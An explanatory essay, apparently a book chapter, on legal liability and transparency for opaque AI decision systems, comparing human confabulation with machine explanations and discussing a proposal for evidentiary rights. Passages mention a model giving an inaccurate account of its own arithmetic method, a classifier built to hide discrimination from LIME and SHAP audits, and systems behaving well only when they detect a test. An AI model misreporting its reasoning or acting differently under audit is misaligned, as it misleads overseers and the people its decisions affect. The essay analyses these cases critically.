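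Berber and Srećković examine a related idea, no-fault compensation, and find that it leaves too much room for abuse. One danger is that companies would have less reason to prevent harm. Suppose every company pays €1 million a year into a fund that compensates victims. A company that spent €200,000 on extra tests and prevented €500,000 of harm would still owe €1 million, so the tests would only add to its expenses. Charging companies more when they cause more harm would reduce the problem. Berber and Srećković also find the moral solutions unsatisfactory, and conclude that society should reconsider whether the benefits of machine learning in high-stakes decisions are worth the costs.

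### Electronic persons

In February 2017 a European Parliament resolution on robotics asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" who would themselves be responsible for repairing the damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year, arguing among other things that the idea overrated what robots could do. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that companies could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. If a delivery company gave its robot a fund of €10,000 and the robot caused an injury costing €100,000, the victim would be €90,000 short unless the company also had to pay.

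The law could prevent this by requiring enough insurance. But then personhood adds little, because the law can require insurance without it, as it does for cars. In 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying, and make people and companies responsible for the harm these systems cause. A legislature can't settle by vote whether a machine has experiences, but the rule about responsibility doesn't depend on the answer, since a company could still owe compensation for harm caused by a system it sold even if that system could suffer.

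### When nobody can prove the defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes the more conventional approach of holding companies liable. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

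Opacity could easily defeat such a claim, so the directive changes what she has to prove. If she makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the company can try to rebut that presumption. Under the directive's preamble, someone suing over an AI system can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

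Suppose these rules applied to the woman whose kidney injury set off no alert. She might show that the predictor misses far more cases in women and that her record contained clear warning signs. If a court found a defect likely, the supplier would have to show that the product wasn't defective, which would be hard if it couldn't explain its own network. The supplier could also argue that an earlier alert wouldn't have saved her kidneys, an argument that has nothing to do with the network's opacity.

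Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and so can a company that substantially modifies a product after its release. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt recover an overpaid fare or helped a European in Mobley's position challenge 100 rejections. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant in Europe would have to turn to data protection law or to discrimination law, which can shift the burden of proof to the employer.

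## Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

A European employer that rejects a job applicant may have to justify the decision under discrimination law. The recruiter gives a reason, such as a lack of experience, and the two sides argue about that, but no court will ask for a record of what happened in the recruiter's brain. Some philosophers think software should be treated the same way. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how much they get from one another.

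### The double standard argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who make decisions are opaque. The reasons they give often differ from the mental process behind the decision.
2. Society accepts those reasons anyway and doesn't ask for an account of the process.
3. Software can supply reasons of the same kind.
4. The transparency a decision requires depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
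5. Machines therefore owe people reasons of this kind, not an account of their internal workings.

Zerilli and colleagues explain what kind of reasons they mean by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" for explaining behaviour. From the physical stance, one explains the toy loan network's refusal by the currents in a chip. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and describes how the units turn the applicant's income and debt into a score. From the intentional stance, one ignores the design too and treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals, so that it refuses the applicant because it aims to lend to people who will repay and "believes" that her debts are too high.

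People mostly explain one another from the intentional stance. If a woman stays home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice without any account of her neurons. But Dennett requires such an explanation to reliably predict what the system will do. If the loan network refused one applicant because it "believed" her debts were too high, it should also refuse the next person with the same income and debts.

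Zerilli and colleagues think existing methods can already produce something close to such reasons. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night. They object to proposals that demand fuller explanations. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should deploy AI with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions, even if this delays the use of deep networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that this could keep the networks out of medicine and law, where they might do the most good, even though doctors and judges couldn't meet the standard either.

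They do want high-stakes decisions to get regular performance audits, whoever makes them. They also consider the objection that one algorithm may judge millions of people, and answer that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. In their view, a decision that affects more people has higher stakes and so should meet a higher standard, whether a person or a machine makes it.

### How well people know their own reasons

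The classic evidence for the first premise comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), none of them gave the position as a reason, and when asked, virtually all denied that it could have mattered.

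Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When asked why they prefer a pair of stockings, for example, people work out what would plausibly make someone prefer it and report that. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method, although it had used a different one.

The stocking study leaves some room for doubt, though. A shopper who felt each pair from left to right may really have found the last one smoothest because of its position. Her stated reason would then be incomplete rather than invented.

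This is harder to say about choice blindness, which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13 percent of these switches at the time, and at most 26 percent if we include switches they later said they had suspected. When they missed a switch, they usually defended a choice they hadn't made. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

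According to The Psychologist, interviews afterwards suggested that participants who didn't mention the switch had failed to notice it, rather than keeping quiet out of politeness. Their explanations for the switched faces also resembled those for their real choices in emotion, detail and confidence, so a listener could hardly have told them apart.

The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and picked a favourite. The researchers secretly swapped the contents of the jars, then had the shoppers sample their favourite again and explain their choice. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents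 these experiments as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers had cited but nobody had turned into an experimental programme.

None of this shows how often people are wrong about their reasons for decisions they really made. A switch guarantees that the stated reason is false, much as a planted hint guarantees that a language model has something to disclose. Choosing jam also matters less to most people than refusing a loan, and a loan officer with a written policy can base the decision on more than taste. But training doesn't remove the problem. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review of legal psychology that found prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors similarly, although most of them do their best to be impartial.

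People also seem to overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Young (2022) describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, participants read about a person or an algorithm that predicted reoffending, looked for disease on an MRI scan or chose whom to hire from video interviews. They reported understanding the person better. Another group first had to explain how the decision would work, an exercise known to reduce overconfidence. This lowered ratings of understanding for both, but more for the person, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

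Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people assume experts think the way they do. To test this, they asked some participants to reflect on how they differed from a radiologist, and others on how they differed from an algorithm. This reduced participants' claimed understanding of the radiologist but not of the algorithm.

This is good evidence about why people demand more explanation from machines, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to, since they could have a bad reason for the demand when a good one exists. The first premise is also only that the reasons people give are often inaccurate. To conclude that machines are at least as transparent as people, we would need to compare how often each gives inaccurate reasons, and the philosopher Uwe Peters, a critic of the argument, knew of no experiment that had done so.

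### Explanations from design

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed all 189 people on board in October 2018. Software that controlled the plane's angle relied on a single sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down.

From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is accurate but nearly useless, because many different designs could have produced the same false belief. Engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know that one faulty sensor was enough to cause a crash. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that in such cases an explanation in terms of design is better than one in terms of beliefs.

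They anticipate the reply that people sometimes need design explanations too. If a man with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities, the right explanation is the disorder, not a desire to insult people. But doctors often can't explain human behaviour this way, because they don't know enough about how the brain produces intentions, whereas engineers usually know much more about how they built a program. Engineers can also change the program, so they are more responsible for what it does than for what other people do. Since everyone agrees that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably possible, machines should be more transparent than people.

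The Boeing example is weaker evidence about deep networks than it seems, because the software followed rules that engineers had written, and anyone with access could explain its behavior from the design. The Tempe crash is a better test, but it only partly supports the argument. Investigators could explain the car's wrong predictions from rules in its design, but not its wrong labels, which came from the learned part of the system.

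Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with what a decision-maker owes the person affected, but accident investigators need different information. After a bus crash, they may test the driver's blood and check how long he had slept, even though passengers never get such details about an ordinary journey.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument challenges the third premise, that software can supply reasons. Suppose a network that looks for dogs in pictures has 1,200 inputs, one for each pixel, and relies heavily on a quantity like this:

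x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

A network may detect dogs in pictures through a computation that corresponds to no belief about dogs that anyone can state. It may be true of one picture that the network would have found a dog if pixel 2 had been blue. But the colour of pixel 2 may make no difference in the next picture, so a "belief" about pixel 2 fails Dennett's test because it doesn't predict the network's behaviour. Such a network has been called a proper black box. A simplified account of it might sound like a reason, but nobody could check whether the account was faithful.

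The networks that recognised patients' race from X-rays fit this description well, but not every network does. When researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku, its suggestion changed as one would expect if it had "believed" the woman had the disease. So whether a network has beliefs anyone can state depends on the network and on how well researchers understand it at the time.

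For true black boxes, Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must use design explanations. A design explanation of the race networks would help little, because it would list several million weights, which the researchers already had. If a system provides neither a stated belief nor a design that anyone can follow, a stricter duty to explain won't produce an explanation. It can only stop organisations from using the system or make them justify it in some other way, such as by a trial.

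### Giving a reason and keeping to it

Peters accepts much of the evidence on confabulation but thinks it leaves out what people do after they give a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has taken on a commitment. She knows colleagues will call her inconsistent if she hires someone with even less experience the next day, so she tends to bring her later decisions into line with what she said. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because stating a belief partly creates it.

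Some choice blindness studies support this. When researchers later showed participants the same faces again, those who had defended a switched face tended to choose it. In a study of political attitudes, researchers had people rate a policy statement, then falsely told them they had endorsed the opposite view. Many didn't notice and defended that view, and among those who gave reasons, the change in attitude was still there a week later.

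A separate explanation program does not change how the network it describes makes decisions. Peters gives the example of a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explanation program gives age as the reason, because the two are correlated in the records. If a judge made the same mistake about her own reasoning, she might start to base her decisions on age, as she had said she did. The network will keep using ethnicity, so the program's explanation will stay wrong until somebody corrects it.

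The argument explains why people reasonably trust the reasons others give in general, but it does little for someone who has already been judged. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant because of her accent, sincerely believes he refused her because of her debts, and from then on refuses everyone with similar debts. He has become more predictable, but the first applicant still received a false reason, and he now refuses others under a rule he made up to explain a prejudiced decision.

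Mindshaping also depends on somebody noticing when people's decisions don't match the reasons they give. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly act on their stated reasons. But the officer's applicants never see one another's files, so they can't detect inconsistencies to complain about. Peters does say the effect should be strongest where colleagues check one another, as in hospitals and courts.

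Language models complicate the contrast because a reason the model has written can influence the rest of the conversation. A bank could also include its past decisions and reasons in the instructions for every new application. The model might then decide similar cases more consistently, although the commitment would be the bank's. If nobody tells customers how this works, Peters's warning about explanations applies. People trust a reason partly because they assume whoever gave it will stick to it, and a fluent paragraph from a machine encourages that assumption whether or not it is true.

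Peters adds that human intuition may have better origins than a network's output. A doctor who no longer remembers why a rash worries her may once have learned the reason from a teacher, and practised until she no longer had to think about it. Her hunch would be opaque but rest on medical knowledge, whereas a network's response comes from correlations that nobody reviewed. This is plausible for a well-trained doctor, but people also absorb prejudices through repetition, as Peters concedes. The doctor can't tell by introspection whether her hunch comes from medical knowledge or prejudice.

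### What the person judged is owed

Three other critics, David Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl, argue that people who make decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that relying on an opaque system can breach this duty. On this view, a loan officer who follows a score may wrong the applicant even if the score is accurate. The officer can't tell whether the score reflects the applicant's record or postcode, so she can't honestly say that she considered the right things.

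An officer who relies on her own hunch may be in much the same position, as the stockings experiment suggests. One difference is that she can make a visible effort to ignore postcodes if the bank tells her to, for instance by covering that line of the form. The bank can also delete the postcode from a network's input, but the network may reconstruct it from other details without anyone intending it or noticing.

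Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that opacity takes away people's control over their own lives. A job candidate who learns that he was rejected for weak references can find better ones before he applies again, but he can't plan if he doesn't know what counted. This would be a problem even if the system were accurate and unbiased and someone double-checked its results. Vaassen defines transparency as being in a position to understand what caused an outcome, so a useful explanation has to tell the candidate which changes would make a difference, but it doesn't have to describe the system's internals.

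People and machines can be held to the same standard here. A hiring committee that gives no reasons harms a candidate's plans as much as a machine that gives none. A confabulated reason may be worse than none, because if the committee blames his references when the real cause was his age, he will waste months finding new ones. The argument is therefore harder on human decision-makers than Zerilli and colleagues are. They infer from human opacity that opacity is acceptable in machines too, but one could equally infer that people have been held to too low a standard.

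Good advice about the employer's model may also become useless if the employer replaces the model before the candidate can act on the advice.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants for the sake of argument that machines are at least as transparent as people. He denies that this settles the question, which he thinks depends on the kind of process that remains hidden. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same in everyone. People evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and their hidden processes produce familiar mistakes. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals, so their hidden processes may be new.

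His most dramatic example is the fear that an AI might follow an instruction in a bizarre way that destroys humanity, which no human official would do. He also has more ordinary examples, such as discrimination. People will go on being racist in fairly predictable ways, but a machine may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. A plausible reason given afterwards makes this worse, because it reassures people while the actual process goes unexamined.

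The shortcuts described earlier support Hill. It's hard to imagine a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia from the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, or who misses a disease because of a racial signal in the finest texture of the image. Radiologists have prejudices, but those that depend on seeing the patient can't affect how they read an anonymous scan. An investigator who knows what people can perceive knows where to look for the cause of a radiologist's mistake, but she may not know where to begin with a network's.

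People are opaque in more varied ways than Hill suggests. Individuals form odd habits from their own experience, and two judges may treat the same defendant very differently for reasons neither could identify. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that human mistakes fall within a range people know something about, which seems right.

It is less clear that transparency is the remedy. If the danger is that machines make unfamiliar mistakes, explanations help only when they accurately describe how the machine reached its decision, and many don't. Testing machines on unusual cases might reveal more. Hill gives a good reason to examine machines more closely than people, but not necessarily a reason to demand better explanations from them.

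Hill also concedes that perhaps there would be no relevant difference between opaque AI and people if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as a human being. This concession has become more important since, because most of the field has converged on transformers and many companies now rent language models from the same few suppliers. So one might think that his argument is losing force.

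The case for holding machines to a higher standard than people has weakened somewhat as AI systems have come closer to being of one kind. Researchers who learn how one popular model fails learn something about thousands of products, and a regulator can test a shared model once instead of examining each company's own. But models with a common design can still behave differently. In tests that planted hints in the questions, some models disclosed the hints far more often than others. Models also still change quickly. Newer ones do more of their reasoning unseen, so what people learned by watching last year's model may not hold for this year's.

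Uniformity makes machines easier to study, but it doesn't make them safe. When a million decisions depend on one new model, an undiscovered fault does more harm because it occurs everywhere at once, as with the lenders who shared a component. Society has usually had centuries to build courts, appeals and second opinions around the weaknesses people share, but it has not had that time with a new model.

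### The comparison with experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides should compare machines with experts instead of ordinary decision-makers, who have to give reasons that most people can follow, as experts do not. A patient can't follow all of her doctor's reasoning without something like the doctor's training, yet she is right to rely on him, and would often be foolish to trust her own judgment instead. She trusts him because institutions have checked him, including the medical board that licensed him and can take the licence away.

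If transparency is mostly a means of establishing trust, then other means might do, and opaque systems could earn trust as doctors do. Ross adapts three conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig's work on when a layperson should defer to an expert. An organisation may use an opaque system for an important decision only if:

- neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the same scale
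- no transparent model could practically do it
- nobody can explain the system well enough in the time available

A deep network for credit scoring would probably fail the second condition, because readable models often do about as well on financial records. A network that reads millions of scans might pass. Ross accepts that many systems already in use would not, and adds that the benefits must outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone.

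The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a doctor is opaque to her patients but much less so to other doctors. A colleague can ask why she ruled out a blood clot and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Medical boards and expert witnesses work this way. An inference-opaque network is opaque to its own engineers, so no peers can question its reasoning. Choice blindness reduces this difference a little, since the doctor's answer may not describe her actual reasons, but her colleague can still judge whether the answer would justify the treatment.

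Ross relies instead on track records and agreement. Human institutions proved themselves over generations, and AI has not had that time. One suggestion, to count epochs (passes through the training data) in place of years of experience, seems mistaken. Fifty passes through the X-rays from two hospitals would have taught the pneumonia network nothing about a third, and might have made it rely even more on which hospital an X-ray came from. A medical career is informative because new patients keep arriving and some prove the doctor wrong.

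A better suggestion from Ross is to build several opaque models with different designs and different data and see whether they agree. When independent experts reach the same conclusion, a layperson has good reason to believe it. This kind of independence is harder to get when many products rely on the same few language models. Three products built on one supplier's model may agree because they share its mistakes, so their agreement is little more evidence than the output of one.

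### What one can do to a machine but not to a person

Søgaard turns the double standard argument around. In his example, a doctor named Mary has treated many patients with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing falters during sleep, and by coincidence all of them had bushy eyebrows. Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and sleeps badly, comes to see her, and she diagnoses him with sleep apnoea. He notices her looking at his eyebrows and complains to the health board. Mary can't confirm or deny that his eyebrows biased her, because she may not be aware of the bias and may not even remember her earlier patients' faces.

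If a network had made the diagnosis, investigators could in principle inspect every step of its calculation, as well as its training history if somebody had stored it. No brain scanner can provide a comparable record for Mary, and a full record of how she learned would have to cover her whole life. Søgaard therefore considers networks less opaque than people in practice.

A list of calculations isn't an explanation, as the race networks show, so he claims too much there. A network's greater advantage is that investigators can run it again. Suppose the board gives it 1,000 patient files, each in two versions that differ only in the eyebrows. If it diagnoses sleep apnoea in 600 of the bushy versions and 400 of the others, the eyebrows clearly matter. Mary might agree to judge 40 invented patients, half of them with bushy eyebrows. If she diagnosed sleep apnoea in 12 of the 20 with bushy eyebrows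 and 8 of the rest, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. She would also know by then what the board was looking for.

Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2019 that machines with much more potential than people might deserve a stricter standard. They saw no such case for transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since argued this, and so has Søgaard. If they are right, even if only about testing, the exception that Zerilli and colleagues allowed applies to transparency too. Privacy is another reason for a stricter standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people have a right to privacy and machines don't, and the board can query a network a thousand times without intruding on anyone.

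*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) turns this possibility into a legal proposal. An explanation tells people why they were refused, but it doesn't let them show that the refusal was wrong. Stewart wants them to have evidentiary rights, meaning access to evidence they can use to challenge a decision. The main right would let a person submit altered versions of her application to the system that judged her and see what changes.

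In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. She has learned nothing about the program's weights, but the employer now has to justify the difference. Under the proposal, she could request access within 30 days and make up to 50 queries, and the company would have to use the same version of the model that rejected her.

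A company's counterfactual explanation also shows the effect of a change, but the company chooses which change to report. Here Maria chooses, so she could test a factor like the postcode that the toy bank left out of its letter. She still has to guess what to test, and she won't find a signal as obscure as the one in the X-rays with 50 queries.

To see whether evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025 and sorted them by how much evidence the challengers obtained.

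| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the cases that had ended, 93 percent of challengers with some access succeeded, compared with 9 percent of those with none. The six challenges that failed despite full access were all claims against online platforms, which a US law shields from much liability.

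The gap is too large to accept without scrutiny. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers avoid cases they can't prove and that a strong case may help someone both get the evidence and win. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and as having none if they alleged only general bias. This adds to the problem, because people with specific claims would probably win more often whatever access they had. One person did all the coding, and only 11 of the disputes without access had ended. The figures fit the proposal, but they can't show that access would have changed the results.

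The stronger argument for the proposal is that this kind of testing already works on people, though more crudely. In the United States, testers have posed as home-seekers since 1968 to see whether landlords treat matched applicants differently. They can expose a pattern, but they can't rerun one landlord's decision about one family. Maria can come much closer to doing this with software.

Companies might cheat, as carmakers did with emissions tests, by making the system behave well whenever it detects a test. The classifier built to hide its discrimination from LIME and SHAP worked in much the same way. Stewart suggests unannounced audits that use unusual alterations, as well as penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

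Many companies would also say that a person made the final decision. Stewart answers that the employer must still account for a score that jumps when Maria changes her graduation year. The employer needs to justify the jump if the score influenced the recruiter, and should explain why it uses the software if it didn't. The recruiter's own judgment would still be as hard to test as Mary's diagnosis.
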